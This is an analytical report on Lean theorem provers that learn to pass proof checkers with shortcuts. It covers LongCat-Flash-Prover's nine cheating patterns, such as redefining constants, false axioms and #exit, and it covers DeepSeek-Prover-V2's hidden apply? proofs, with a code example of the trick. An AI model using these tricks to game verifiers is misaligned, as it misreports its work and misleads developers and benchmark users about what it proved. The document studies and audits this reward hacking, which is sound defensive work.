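The experiment used one small model, and other models may be less prone to hacking. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi describe work by Khalifa and colleagues in which only two of eight models learned to overwrite a test harness through reinforcement learning alone. Gupta and Joshi also note that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. Tan and the Python team used Qwen models too. Rates from these studies may not apply to provers built on other models.

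### Accepted proofs as training data

Shortcuts can also spread through the training data. In expert iteration, a model attempts many problems, and the developers fine-tune it on the proofs that the checker accepts, then repeat the process. Tan says the successful proofs are fed back to help the model progress to harder problems.

Suppose that 0.1% of attempts use a shortcut that always passes, and honest attempts succeed 30% of the time. Shortcuts then make up about 0.33% of the accepted proofs. If the fine-tuned model reproduces that mix, the odds of a shortcut grow 3.3-fold per round, and after six rounds shortcuts make up more than half of all attempts. On problems where honest attempts succeed only 1% of the time, shortcuts make up 9% of the accepted proofs after one round. On problems the model can't solve, all the accepted proofs are shortcuts. Developers who keep one proof per problem,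 to stop easy theorems from dominating, give the shortcuts on these harder problems the same weight as genuine proofs of easy theorems.

According to Gupta and Joshi, Khalifa and colleagues tested whether a few bad examples are enough to cause hacking by fine-tuning six models on worked solutions, 1.2% of which contained hacking, and then training them with reinforcement learning. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. This is weak evidence that bad examples make hacking more likely, because two of eight models learned to hack without them. It is better evidence that bad examples make hacking more harmful, because the true performance of those other two models only levelled off. Filtering the examples by true reward removed the inherited hacking. For a prover, the equivalent is to run the strict check before a proof enters the training set, not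 only when reporting final results.

### More attempts per problem

Repeated sampling can produce more spurious solutions without any training. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of a spurious pass, the chance of at least one in N independent attempts is 1 − 0.999^N, or about 3% for 32 attempts, 12% for 128 and 64% for 1,024. Tan notes that Goedel-Prover, a model that writes Lean proofs, tried up to 25,600 candidates on its hardest problems. At that number, even a shortcut that works once in 100,000 attempts has a 23% chance of appearing.

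These extra passes fall mostly on problems where the model has no honest solution. Consider a benchmark of 100 problems, of which the model can solve 60, with a 30% chance on each attempt, and can't solve the other 40 at all:

| Attempts per problem | Genuinely solved | Only spurious passes | Raw Pass@N | Share of solved problems that are spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 60 | 1.3 | 61% | 2% |
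| 128 | 60 | 4.8 | 65% | 7% |
| 1,024 | 60 | 25.6 | 86% | 30% |

By 32 attempts the model has almost certainly solved all 60 problems within its reach, so every later gain is spurious. The model and its shortcut rate per attempt are the same in every row. The shortcut would barely show up on a benchmark of mostly solvable problems, which may be part of why Vamshi and Yang found many admitted steps on PutnamBench and none on miniF2F.

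The calculation assumes that the shortcut is equally available on every problem, which is unlikely. Suppose it works on only one problem in ten, with a 1% chance per attempt there. The average is still 0.1%. With 32 attempts, the expected share of problems with a spurious pass is 2.8%, almost the same as before. With 1,024 attempts it is 10%, compared with 64% before, because nearly every problem where the shortcut works already has a spurious pass. Readers therefore can't use a per-attempt rate to predict the result of a large search unless the researchers also report how the spurious passes were spread across problems.

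Heavy sampling can also add shortcuts to the training data in expert iteration. If developers collect that data by making 1,024 attempts at each of 1,000 problems that the model can't solve, and the 0.1% rate applies to all of them, about 640 problems will yield an accepted proof. Without a strict check, these proofs go into the next round of training as solutions to the hardest problems in the set.

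## Shortcut rates in Lean provers during training

In March 2026 the Chinese technology company Meituan published LongCat-Flash-Prover, an open Lean prover with 560 billion parameters. Partway through reinforcement learning, the model began passing the checker with proofs that did not prove the original theorems. The team found the fault, repaired the reward and restarted the run. They then used the same checks to score one model from the original run and one from the restarted run. The paper, *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, is probably the clearest account of shortcuts appearing while a Lean prover was still in training.

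### The surge at step 80

The model learned to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, sketch proofs as chains of lemmas, and write full proofs. During an attempt, it could call Lean, read the error messages and revise its answer. This feedback makes tricks easier to find, because the model learns within a single attempt whether odd code compiles.

Around the 80th training step (a step is one update of the model's parameters), the share of training attempts that passed rose sharply. The team found this suspicious and examined how the pipeline scored proofs. Following existing open-source practice, the pipeline only compiled the file and compared the target theorem's definition with the original, so the model could edit everything else.

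Provers need some of that freedom, since a real proof often imports libraries and introduces its own lemmas and definitions. But the meaning of a theorem depends on the definitions above it. The paper illustrates this with a problem from the 2025 Putnam, a university mathematics competition. The theorem says that a nonempty set S of positive integers must contain every positive integer if, for every n in S, all positive divisors of 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ are also in S. Suppose the theorem refers to 2025 through a constant called `year`, which the file defines. If the model changes that definition to 15, the difference becomes 0. Every positive integer divides 0, so S contains them all, and the proof takes a few lines. The text of the theorem hasn't changed, and Lean correctly accepts the proof because it proves what the file now states.

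The team fixed this with a small parser that compares the file's syntax tree to that of the original problem, so the reward could take the whole file into account. They resumed training from step 80 with this check.

To measure the effect, the team had the unrepaired model at step 100 and the repaired model at step 96 write proofs for 1,024 training cases.

| Proofs that | Unrepaired run, step 100 | Repaired run, step 96 |
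|---|---|---|
| compile | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| and keep the target theorem | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| and pass the syntax-tree check | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

The original pipeline would have rewarded 999 of the unrepaired model's proofs, but 713 of those failed the syntax-tree check, a shortcut rate of 71.4%. For the repaired model, 203 of the 702 proofs it would have rewarded failed, or 28.9%. Shortcuts made up 69.6% of all the unrepaired model's attempts and 19.8% of the repaired model's.

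The unrepaired model leads by 29 percentage points on the original pipeline's count but trails by 21 points on the strict count. If each model wrote one proof per case for the same cases, the repaired model acceptably proved at least 213 cases that the unrepaired model did not. Some of this difference may come from the 16 steps the repaired model spent practising honest proofs. Still, the difference suggests that shortcuts had replaced honest proofs on problems the unrepaired model could have solved, as they do in the selection model.

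The target-theorem comparison removed only 4 of the unrepaired model's 1,003 compiled proofs. Training had rewarded only proofs that passed this comparison, so the model had already learned to satisfy it, and the low count doesn't show that models rarely tamper with theorems. The same could happen with the syntax-tree check. If a later model trained on that check for hundreds of steps almost never failed it, the model might have stopped taking shortcuts or found some that the check misses. Distinguishing these possibilities would require a check that wasn't used in training.

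### Nine cheating patterns

The paper's appendix sorts the shortcuts into nine patterns, with an illustration of each but no count of how often the model used it.

Four of the patterns change what the theorem means without changing its wording. The model can alter a definition that came with the problem, as with `year`, or redefine a standard notion, for example by making exponentiation return 0 for every input. It can also add a local instance. Instances determine what a symbol such as "divides" means for a particular type, and the paper's example adds one that makes every number divide every other. Finally, the model can use Lean's macro and notation commands, which change how Lean interprets the text.

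In another two patterns, the model adds an assumption by declaring either a false axiom or a global variable that gives the theorem an extra, contradictory premise. Two more prevent a proper check. A model can put the `#exit` command above the theorem, so that Lean stops reading before it reaches the theorem but a text comparison still finds the theorem intact. The keywords `unsafe` and `partial` relax Lean's safety rules, and in the paper's example `unsafe` lets the proof use the theorem it is meant to prove. The last and crudest pattern replaces the theorem with a trivial one of the same name.

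An axiom audit would catch the false axiom but not the `year` proof, which is complete and needs no unusual axioms. The syntax-tree check may miss an admitted step that a tactic hides, which is what Vamshi and Yang were looking for. So the 71% here and the 44% they found for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on PutnamBench measure largely different shortcuts, and comparing them gives little evidence about which model is more prone to shortcuts.

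Some of the forbidden constructs are also a normal part of LongCat's system. When the model writes a sketch, it is expected to produce lemmas that end in `sorry`. The system can also run a tree search that splits a hard theorem into lemmas. To save space, it shows the model each lemma already proved as an axiom, without its proof. A check for this mode must distinguish these supplied axioms from any that the model invents. The tree search prompt forbids new axioms and false lemmas introduced to derive a contradiction. It also lets the model answer that a theorem is unprovable. This option seems a sensible safeguard, but the prompt comes with no measurement of how much it helps.

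### Why the repaired model still had a high rate

According to the paper, the repair effectively suppressed cheating. The evidence is the training curve, in which the pass rate no longer surges, and the results in the table. But a shortcut rate of 28.9% is too high to call the problem solved, unless many of the rejected proofs were honest.

One possible explanation is that the model hadn't had time to unlearn the shortcuts. Training resumed from step 80, when the surge was already under way, and the team tested the repaired model only 16 steps later. In the selection model, if shortcuts earn nothing and honest attempts succeed about half the time, 16 steps cut the odds of a shortcut to about a fifth of their starting value. To end with shortcuts in 20% of attempts, the model would have had to start with them in about 55%. That is possible mid-surge, but the paper gives no syntax-tree result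 for step 80 to confirm it.

The repaired reward may also have failed to discourage shortcuts on problems where the model found no honest proof. If the reward treated a detected shortcut like any other failed proof, every attempt in a group with no honest success would score the same, so the group would provide no training signal. The model would give up shortcuts on problems it could sometimes solve and keep using them on the rest. Ma and colleagues' scoring would avoid this by putting a detected shortcut below an honest failure.

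False alarms may explain the rest. Honest Lean authors also use local instances, notation and global variables, so a strict comparison of syntax trees could reject some valid proofs.

Measuring again later in training would help separate these explanations. Leftover habits should have faded by then. Shortcuts that survive for lack of pressure should remain on the hardest problems, while false alarms should also appear on easy problems that the model can solve without a shortcut. The team could also have people read a random sample of the 203 rejected proofs. If they read 30 and all were shortcuts, the rule of three would put the share of false alarms below about 10%.

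### How much weight the figures can bear

Sampling error can't explain the difference between the two runs. With about 1,000 and 700 passes, the margin of error on each rate is roughly three percentage points. The bigger uncertainty is how much results vary from run to run, because the comparison uses only one model from each. With a different random seed, a model might have found a shortcut earlier, later or not at all. The four-step gap between the two models probably matters less, though rates can change quickly in the middle of a surge.

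The same team wrote the detector and reported its results, and it identified the patterns by studying proofs from the model that had learned to cheat. The paper doesn't say how many valid proofs the detector rejects. However, the table itself limits how much false alarms could matter. Take the extreme case, in which all 203 rejected proofs from the repaired model were honest, and suppose that the detector rejects honest proofs from both models equally often:

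```
honest proofs that pass the check = 499 / 702 = 71%
honest proofs at step 100         = 286 / 0.71 ≈ 402
shortcuts at step 100             = 999 − 402 = 597, or 60% of passes
```

On these assumptions, the unrepaired model's shortcut rate was between 60% and 71%, and the repaired model's was between 0% and 29%. The evidence that the shortcut became dominant is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how much of it remained after the repair.

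The detector could also have missed shortcuts, which would make both rates too low. The team's Lean server ran version 4.15, which still had the `apply?` bug, and none of the nine patterns covers it. The detector also would not catch a valid proof of a mistranslated problem. The team's own models wrote many of the training statements, and two language models voted on whether each one matched the original wording. If they approved a mistranslation that was too easy to prove, a proof of it would count as a genuine pass.

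The rates also don't apply to problems in general, because the team chose reinforcement-learning problems that the model had passed sometimes but not always. Such problems give a learning signal, but the 1,024 cases are not a random sample of what users would ask for.

The team found the problem because it was large enough to see in the pass rate. If attempts without shortcuts succeed half the time, shortcuts in 5% of attempts raise the pass rate by only about 2.5 points, which looks like ordinary progress. A prover whose shortcut rate levelled off at 5% might never prompt an investigation, so a smooth training curve is weak evidence that a run was free of shortcuts.

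The pipeline also used pass rates to choose later training problems. It kept unsolved problems for later rounds and dropped those that the model solved on every attempt for two or more rounds in a row. Without the repaired check, it would have treated problems that the model always passed by cheating as mastered and dropped them. When a problem had several accepted proofs, the pipeline kept one for fine-tuning, favouring shorter answers and those with fewer tool calls. Shortcuts are often very short, so this rule would have tended to choose them over honest proofs of the same theorem.

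### Other provers trained with verifier reward

Other developers' rules for accepting a proof range from relying on Lean's check to comparing the whole statement. In *Leanabell-Prover*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train two existing provers with seven billion parameters each. A proof received a reward if Lean validated all of it, and a penalty if it had a serious error, such as an unsolved goal. The team ignored warnings, such as those for unnecessary steps, as long as verification succeeded. But Lean also gives only a warning for `sorry`, which admits a step without proof. Whether a proof using `sorry` could have received the reward depends on what the team's code counted as full validation. The team's description doesn't specify this or report how many accepted proofs a stricter check would reject.

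If a shortcut did pass, training would have reinforced it strongly. In GRPO, when only one of a group's K attempts passes, that attempt has an advantage of √(K − 1), whatever the two reward values are. Leanabell-Prover trained with groups of 32, so a single spurious pass would get an advantage of about +5.6, compared with +2.65 in Tan's groups of eight.

Kim and Yun (2026) give partial credit in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*. Their reward has one component for the whole proof, which is 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 otherwise, and another for each tactic. If the proof passes, every tactic scores 1. If it fails, tactics before the first error get one score and those from the error onwards get another. Like other forms of partial credit, this should reduce the relative advantage of a rare shortcut.

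The same rule could also create new shortcuts. Kim and Yun count any tactic that Lean does not mark as an error as sound, even if it makes no progress toward a proof. That includes `sorry`, so the reward would need a separate filter to exclude it. A model might also gain credit by adding harmless tactics before the point where it gets stuck. Whether this raises its total reward depends on the scores for sound and unsound tactics. And when a spurious proof passes, every tactic in it gets full credit, including the one that hid the gap.

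According to *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, Kimina-Prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, Leanabell-Prover-V2, StepFun-Prover and Seed-Prover 1.5 also learned from verifier feedback. Tan describes Kimina-Prover as large-scale reinforcement learning on a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. The abstract of Lin, Tang and colleagues' *Goedel-Prover-V2* describes expert iteration, reinforcement learning and training in self-correction, in which the prover revises its proof after reading Lean's feedback. Kim and Yun cite Leanabell-Prover-V2 as one of the few earlier attempts to learn from feedback more detailed than pass or fail. These brief descriptions cover the learning method but not the rules for accepting a proof, so they don't show how often the provers used shortcuts. The rate can't be assumed to be zero or to match LongCat's 71%.

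Shared software is one reason to ask whether other provers also learned shortcuts. The LongCat team based its Lean server on Kimina Lean Server, an open-source tool for checking many proofs in parallel during training and search. Vamshi and Yang, who used the tool to guide their tree search, say it reports whether a proof compiled, any errors and any use of `sorry`. A team that based its reward only on those results would not be checking whether the prover had changed the theorem. Developers can add that check themselves, as LongCat did in two stages, so use of the server doesn't show that a prover learned shortcuts.

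*daVinci-Prover* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter rule. The prover edits a file in a separate workspace and receives Lean's feedback after each change. Drafts may contain placeholders, but an episode succeeds only if the finished proof passes strict verification and the theorem's declaration and elaborated type match the original. The elaborated type is the statement after Lean has worked out what every symbol means, so it would show a substituted instance or an extra premise. A changed definition such as `year` is harder to catch because the type contains only the name, so a check must also compare what the name stands for. In evaluation, the team also rejects any proof that introduces an axiom or a local instance, which would block two of LongCat's nine patterns outright. The paper doesn't report how many proofs were rejected under this rule.

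The training described for daVinci-Prover is supervised, so no verifier reward pushes the model towards shortcuts, but it can still learn them from its training examples. The team fine-tuned its models on about 36,000 successful proof attempts by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731. Most of the problems came from a set of about 99,000 that the team calls unverified. If some of these have contradictory hypotheses, as the early CombiBench problem did, a proof that exploits the contradiction passes every check on the list, and the smaller model learns from it.

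Teams also train on proofs that other teams collected, so a shortcut that one team's check missed could reach another team's model. *OProver* (2026) presents provers with 8 and 32 billion parameters, trained by alternating fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. After each round, the developers add the current prover's verified proofs and repairs to a shared collection of about 6.86 million proofs accepted by the Lean compiler. The prover also retrieves examples from this collection while it works on new theorems. If 0.1% of these proofs were spurious, the prover could train on nearly 7,000 spurious proofs and copy from them during a proof. The collection is also one source of daVinci-Prover's training data.

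The time that strict checks take is a likely reason why many training pipelines use weak ones. *AXLE* says that a typical reinforcement-learning step samples thousands of candidate proofs and sends them for verification at once. Each proof must also run in isolation, so that a malformed one can't corrupt later checks on the same machine. Leanabell-Prover used batches of 1,024 proofs. Checking one batch per training step would take about 27 hours of machine time, or 25 minutes on 64 machines, at the median of 95.7 seconds per proof that `comparator` took in *AXLE*'s tests.

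A small audit would take much less machine time. Running the strict check on 30 randomly chosen passes per step would take about 48 minutes of machine time, and would finish in a couple of minutes with the proofs spread over 30 machines. If 1% of passes were spurious, the audit would have a 26% chance of finding at least one at any given step and a 95% chance within ten steps. A team doing this in LongCat's position would probably have caught the shortcut well before it was common enough to show in the pass rate.

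## Published Lean results audited and corrected

Outsiders can rarely inspect a training run, but they can recheck the proofs and scores that developers publish. The best-documented correction concerns DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a pair of Lean provers that DeepSeek released at the end of April 2025. Within a day, members of the Lean community showed that two proofs in the accompanying paper were incomplete.

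### The original scores

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reported results for models with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model solved 217 of the 244 miniF2F test problems (88.9%) with 8,192 attempts per problem, and 49 of 658 PutnamBench problems with 1,024 attempts per problem. Both figures were the best reported at the time. The team scored everything in Lean 4.9.0, then about ten months old. They skipped nine PutnamBench problems that don't work in that version but still counted them in the 658.

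Each model could either reason at length in ordinary language before writing a proof or write the proof directly. Reasoning first gave both models higher scores on miniF2F and on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate textbook problems. On PutnamBench the small model broke the pattern:

| PutnamBench problems solved | 32 attempts | 128 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 671 billion parameters, reasoning first | 22 | 33 | 49 |
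| 671 billion parameters, writing directly | 9 | 11 | 16 |
| 7 billion parameters, reasoning first | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| 7 billion parameters, writing directly | 11 | 15 | 23 |

When it wrote proofs directly, the small model solved 23 problems, about twice as many as when it reasoned first. The large model had not solved 13 of these, so the combined total rose to 62. Ren and colleagues presented this as a skill the small model had discovered through reinforcement learning. Its proofs often used Lean's functions for cardinals, which are the sizes of sets, including infinite ones. The researchers thought this technique helped with problems about the sizes of finite sets, and printed two of the proofs as examples.

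In hindsight, the table contains a warning sign. Increasing the number of attempts from 32 to 1,024 added two problems to the small model's score when it reasoned first and twelve when it wrote the proof directly. Spurious passes would produce this pattern, because they keep accumulating after a model has solved every problem it legitimately can. A real skill that the model rarely used would also produce it, so the scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

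### What readers found

Jiang (2025) started the discussion *DeepSeek-Prover V2* on the Lean community's chat forum on 30 April by pointing to the PutnamBench record. The next day Wang Jingting, who had been trying the small model, noticed that both printed proofs relied on `apply?` and otherwise seemed to prove nothing of substance. Another member ran the first proof through Kimina Lean Server, which accepted it only if an admitted step was allowed. A third member tested both proofs in Lean 4.9.0 and found them incomplete.

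One of the two printed proofs is for a 2005 Putnam problem about an n × n grid of +1s and −1s whose rows are mutually orthogonal, meaning that any two rows multiplied entry by entry sum to zero. The task is to show that if the grid contains an a × b block of 1s, then ab is at most n. The model's proof, which Ammanamanchi and colleagues reprint, turns ab into a cardinal and back, uses `apply?` to get the inequality in that form, and turns n back into an ordinary number. The inequality left to `apply?` is the whole theorem, and the proof never uses the orthogonality of the rows. The other printed proof counts certain pairs of polynomials and also leaves the main step to `apply?`.

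Forum members then checked the miniF2F proofs that DeepSeek had released. Auguste Poiroux, who maintains a tool for running Lean from other programs, rechecked them all in Lean 4.9.0 and found nothing wrong. Pietro Monticone then spotted an `apply?` in one of them, and a text search of the release found no others. That proof was meant to show that non-negative numbers whose product is 1 have a sum at least as large as their count. It stated the standard inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, which implies the result, but used `apply?` instead of proving the inequality. Poiroux's check missed this because he used the same version of Lean as DeepSeek, and that version did not flag the `apply?`.

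The miniF2F proof was in the validation half of the benchmark, so the 88.9% score on the test half did not change. The validation score fell from 222 to 221 of 244, or from 91.0% to 90.6%. However, Ren and colleagues had used the validation problems for training. They collected 220 of the 222 solutions during expert iteration, so the spurious proof was probably in the training data, and later versions of the model would have learned the trick from it.

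### How the admitted step went unreported

When `apply?` finds no library theorem that closes a goal, it admits the goal so the user can continue, and Lean normally warns that the proof is incomplete. Monticone confirmed that Lean 4.9.0 gives this warning when `apply?` is the entire proof of a false statement. The warning is suppressed only if the proof also contains something else.

Lean sorts types into levels, called universes, to avoid paradoxes such as a set of all sets. Ordinary numbers have a fixed level, but cardinals exist at every level. A proof that converts a number into a cardinal can therefore bring in a level that the theorem's statement doesn't mention. Here is the trick in miniature, adapted from a test case that Rute posted in Jiang's thread:

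```
theorem all_equal (a b : Nat) : a = b := by
  have h : Cardinal.toNat a = Cardinal.toNat b := by
    apply?
  simpa using h
```

The theorem claims that any two natural numbers are equal. Ammanamanchi and colleagues explain how Lean 4.9.0 handled proofs of this kind:

1. `apply?` finds nothing that proves the goal, so it admits the goal without recording an error.
2. When Lean puts the finished proof together, it runs into the stray universe level and stops.
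3. Lean has not yet sent the theorem to the kernel or added it to its store of proved theorems. It would have issued the warning about admitted steps at that point, so the warning never appears.
4. No error message appears either, so a script that looks only for errors and warnings counts a pass.

The bug could also hide errors unrelated to `apply?`. Monticone pointed out that both PutnamBench proofs contained such errors, which Lean 4.9.0 had not reported.

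Rute at first called the fault a soundness bug, which would mean that Lean's logic had accepted something false. Patrick Massot, another forum member, objected that the kernel had never accepted the proofs, and that the main failure was in a pipeline that didn't check whether it had. Rute withdrew the term. Massot's description is more useful to developers because a pipeline that always checks that the kernel accepted a proof is also protected against similar faults that nobody has found, whereas the fix in Lean 4.20.0 removes only this one.

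Rute also asked why the model hadn't used `apply?` everywhere if the tactic could close any goal. One reply was that training hadn't gone on long enough. A better explanation seems to be that `apply?` earned a reward only in proofs that also introduced a stray universe level, which a model has little reason to do in competition problems.

A few days later Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, went through the checks that DeepSeek could have run:

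| Check in Lean 4.9.0 | Result for the spurious proofs |
|---|---|
| Build the file | No error |
| Axiom audit | Error, because the theorem doesn't exist |
| `lean4checker` alone | No error, because Lean never stored a theorem to check |
| Comparison with a reference file | Can catch the fault, though the available tool was not designed for this |

`lean4checker` is usually stricter than an axiom audit, but here it misses the fault and the audit catches it. The audit can also fail. In Jiang's thread, Deming Xu tested a false theorem with an admitted step and a stray universe level in two later versions of Lean. In 4.18.0 the audit listed the axiom behind `sorry`, but in a release candidate for 4.19.0 it reported that the theorem used no axioms. A later theorem that cited the false one still failed, because Lean had not stored the false theorem. Running several checks is therefore safer than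 relying on the strictest one.

### Why the PutnamBench record fell to 47

Later papers credit DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with solving 47 PutnamBench problems instead of 49. Lin and colleagues, for example, compare their prover with the 671-billion-parameter model's "record of 47 problems" at 1,024 attempts, but they don't explain the lower number.

The two spurious proofs do not account for the two lost problems, because the small model wrote both proofs and the original 49 counted only the large model's solutions. Removing the spurious proofs would lower the combined total from 62 to 60 and leave the 49 unchanged. Ren and colleagues also noted that the cardinal technique was absent from the large model's outputs.

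The large model must have lost two problems for some other reason. PutnamBench may have contained faulty statements. When the record was announced, Joseph Myers asked on the forum whether validation would check that each proof solved the intended problem and not a mistranslated one. Or the large model may have had invalid proofs of its own. George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, had received DeepSeek's proofs by 5 May and was checking them one by one. The change from 49 to 47 therefore does not show how often the large model used shortcuts.

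Two of the 23 problems the small model solved by writing directly are confirmed to have spurious proofs, so the rate is at least 9%. If the proofs of all 13 problems that only this model solved were spurious, the rate would be 57%, and the remaining 10 solved problems would be close to the 11 it solved by reasoning first. That similarity is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the other 11 of those 13 proofs were wrong.

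### The August 2026 re-audit

The axiom audit that Vamshi and Yang published in August 2026 gives a much better estimate for the small model. They sampled new proofs in Lean 4.15.0 and compared plain sampling, in which the model makes independent attempts, with a tree search that builds a proof plan step by step:

| Method and attempts per problem | Apparently solved | Relied on an admitted step | Left after the audit | Share spurious |
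|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 | 31% |
| Plain sampling, 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 | 44% |
| Tree search, 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 | 41% |
| Tree search, 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 | 43% |

Plain sampling appeared to solve five more problems with 128 attempts than with 32, but only one more passed the audit. Tree search gained 17, of which nine passed. The samples are too small to show whether the share of spurious solutions changed. The 95% confidence interval is about 13% to 58% for 4 out of 13, and about 30% to 58% for 19 out of 44. Vamshi and Yang also ran PutnamBench only once per setting, but averaged their results on other benchmarks over five runs.

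Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the larger number of spurious proofs to the search method, and the table supports this. At 128 attempts, tree search found 2.4 times as many spurious solutions as plain sampling and 2.5 times as many genuine ones. Tree search therefore kept about the same advantage over plain sampling after the audit, even though both scores fell by more than 40%.

Within each problem, the search steers towards branches where more attempts compile. This steering can't add spurious solutions to the count, because the compile signal stays at zero until an attempt compiles, and by then the problem already counts as solved. Steering could reduce the number of genuine solutions if a spurious pass drew the remaining attempts away from a branch that contained a real proof.

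Vamshi and Yang's explanation of why these proofs escaped the ordinary scan is less convincing. They attribute the proofs to the fault in Lean 4.9.0, which they say persists in 4.15.0, but the proof they print as an example contains no cardinals. When they audited that proof, Lean listed the axiom behind `sorry`, so it had stored the theorem, which it did not do in the original fault.

At least that proof may have escaped detection for another reason, such as how the pipeline read the server's report. In Jiang's thread, Kimina Lean Server had reported no errors in one of DeepSeek's printed proofs, but had marked it valid only if `sorry` was allowed. A script that looked only for errors would have accepted that proof. Vamshi and Yang say their scan checked for `sorry`, so this explanation is only a guess. The audit is good evidence that 19 of the 44 solutions were incomplete, but another team's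 scan might have caught some of them without the audit.

The problem also seems specific to this model. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a prover of similar size, solved up to 36 PutnamBench problems in the same experiments, and none of its solutions depended on an admitted step. By the rule of three, the true rate of such solutions for this prover is probably below about 8%. Vamshi and Yang also found no admitted steps in proofs by Kimina's 7-billion-parameter prover, but that result is hard to interpret because they give no PutnamBench total for it.

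On two physics benchmarks, none of the DeepSeek model's successful proofs was spurious. Vamshi and Yang suggest that the model lacks the knowledge of formal physics needed to build a proof around the trick. On the graduate-level benchmark, attempts at only one of 200 problems contained the suspicious constructions, and none of those attempts compiled.

A prover's score can fall on a rerun because of renamed theorems and altered tactics in a newer version of Lean's mathematical library, so a lower score alone doesn't show that the prover used shortcuts. Vamshi and Yang cite a 2025 study by Gu and colleagues, who tested Goedel-Prover-V2-32B with two versions of the library. The model scored 90% on miniF2F with the older version and 80% with the newer one, and its PutnamBench total fell from 86 to 75. To measure shortcuts, an auditor has to apply both the ordinary check and the strict check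 to the same proofs, as Vamshi and Yang did.

### The released proofs that passed

Yang and colleagues used their tool, ProofGate, to audit miniF2F proofs that developers had released, 438 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from Kimina-Prover-72B. None of the 635 contained an admitted step. Under a stricter list of axioms, only 11 failed, all of them Kimina proofs that relied on Lean's compiler.

This seems to conflict with the forum's discovery of a spurious miniF2F proof in DeepSeek's release. But Ren and colleagues claimed 439 solutions (217 in the test half and 222 in the validation half), one more than Yang and colleagues audited. The proof missing from the audit may well be the spurious one.

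DeepSeek could have withdrawn the spurious proof after the forum discussion, or the audit may have dropped it. Yang and colleagues checked each prover's output against the library version its developers had used. In Lean 4.9.0, an axiom audit of the spurious proof returns an error because the theorem doesn't exist, so a script that counted only proofs with a list of axioms would have skipped it. Counting it would make the rate 1 in 439, or 0.2%.

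Neither figure conflicts with the 44% that Vamshi and Yang found for plain sampling on PutnamBench, because these are published proofs of the easier miniF2F problems, and at least some had already been through the forum's checks.

Yang and colleagues also estimated how often the formal statement differed from the original problem. Using SBERT, a model that measures how similar two texts are in meaning, they scored 15.2% of the DeepSeek test items as misaligned. If that share held for all 217 solutions, about 33 would prove something other than the intended problem, a much more serious flaw than one admitted step. But text similarity is a crude way to compare a Lean statement with an English one, since a single missing condition barely changes the wording. The estimate is within 1.2 percentage points of a rate that human experts found in another study, but similar rates don't show that the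 two methods would flag the same problems.

Their third finding is that the files released as Goedel-Prover-V2's miniF2F proofs were the benchmark's own statements with `sorry` in place of each proof. Lin and colleagues report 90.4% on miniF2F for their best model. Outsiders can't confirm that figure from these files, though this doesn't suggest that it is wrong. The team also released the models, so others can generate new proofs and audit those, as Vamshi and Yang did with the smaller model.

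### Scores on corrected statements

Auditing the proofs doesn't help if the statement is faulty. Some faulty statements can't be proved. One that Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined asks for the day t on which t² − 12t + 180 equals 160. The answer is 2, but the statement uses natural numbers, and Lean's natural-number subtraction gives 0 when the result would be negative. At t = 2, Lean computes 4 − 24 as 0 and the whole expression as 180, so the statement is false.

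Other faults make a theorem too easy to prove. One ProofNet exercise is to prove that any group with 312 elements has a certain kind of subgroup for some prime p dividing 312. The Lean version doesn't require p to be prime, so p = 1 satisfies it trivially. In FormalMATH, another problem set, a problem about sums over the divisors of n includes the assumption that a formula holds for every natural number n, including zero. Lean treats zero as having no divisors, so at n = 0 the formula becomes 0 = 1, and a prover can derive anything from it.

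Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers over 13 released versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems with many duplicates. The checkers raised 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a machine-checked certificate of a fault. More than half of the certified faults, 208, were in ProverBench, a set of 325 problems that DeepSeek released alongside its prover. Of those, 199 were axioms in the problem files, which a prover might be able to cite in place of a proof. One problem can have several faults, so these counts are not error rates.

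To see how the faults affect scores, they corrected 20 statements by hand and tested two provers before and after:

| Prover | Original statements | Corrected statements |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

All 20 original statements were unprovable, so correcting them could only raise the scores or leave them unchanged. The experiment shows that unprovable problems can make scores understate a prover's ability, but the size of the effect can't be generalised. Even if all 20 had been in the test half of miniF2F, three more solutions would have added only 1.2 percentage points to the score.

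ProofNet#, a human-corrected version of ProofNet, provides evidence for the opposite effect. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that the provers they tested had lower pass rates after the weakened statements were repaired, but they do not say how much lower.

The two effects can cancel out. If 10 of a benchmark's 244 problems are impossible and 10 are trivial, a prover that solves half of the other 224 will score exactly 50% overall. But one that solves 90% of them will score 86.7%, and one that solves 10% will score 13.3%. Faulty statements therefore narrow the measured gap between strong and weak provers.

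Different teams may also be using different statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues checked seven versions of miniF2F and found between 0 and 13 certified faults in each. Ren and colleagues took the Kimina team's revised version and changed one test problem and two validation problems. Rute wrote that this version still contained many false or vacuous problems, and that one proof in DeepSeek's paper was of a mistranslated theorem. He urged the team not to create another version, because scores are hard to compare without an agreed one.

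A prover's success sometimes reveals an error in how a problem was formulated. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Aristotle, a system made by the company Harmonic, solved one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems by exploiting a formulation weaker than the one he intended. Nobody had noticed the mistranslation until the system produced a trivial proof.

### What leaderboards check now

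Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, validates proofs before he adds a model to the leaderboard. He asked DeepSeek for its proofs on the day of the announcement. Rute recommended that he run both an axiom audit and `lean4checker` on them, since developers' own scores depend on which checks they used.

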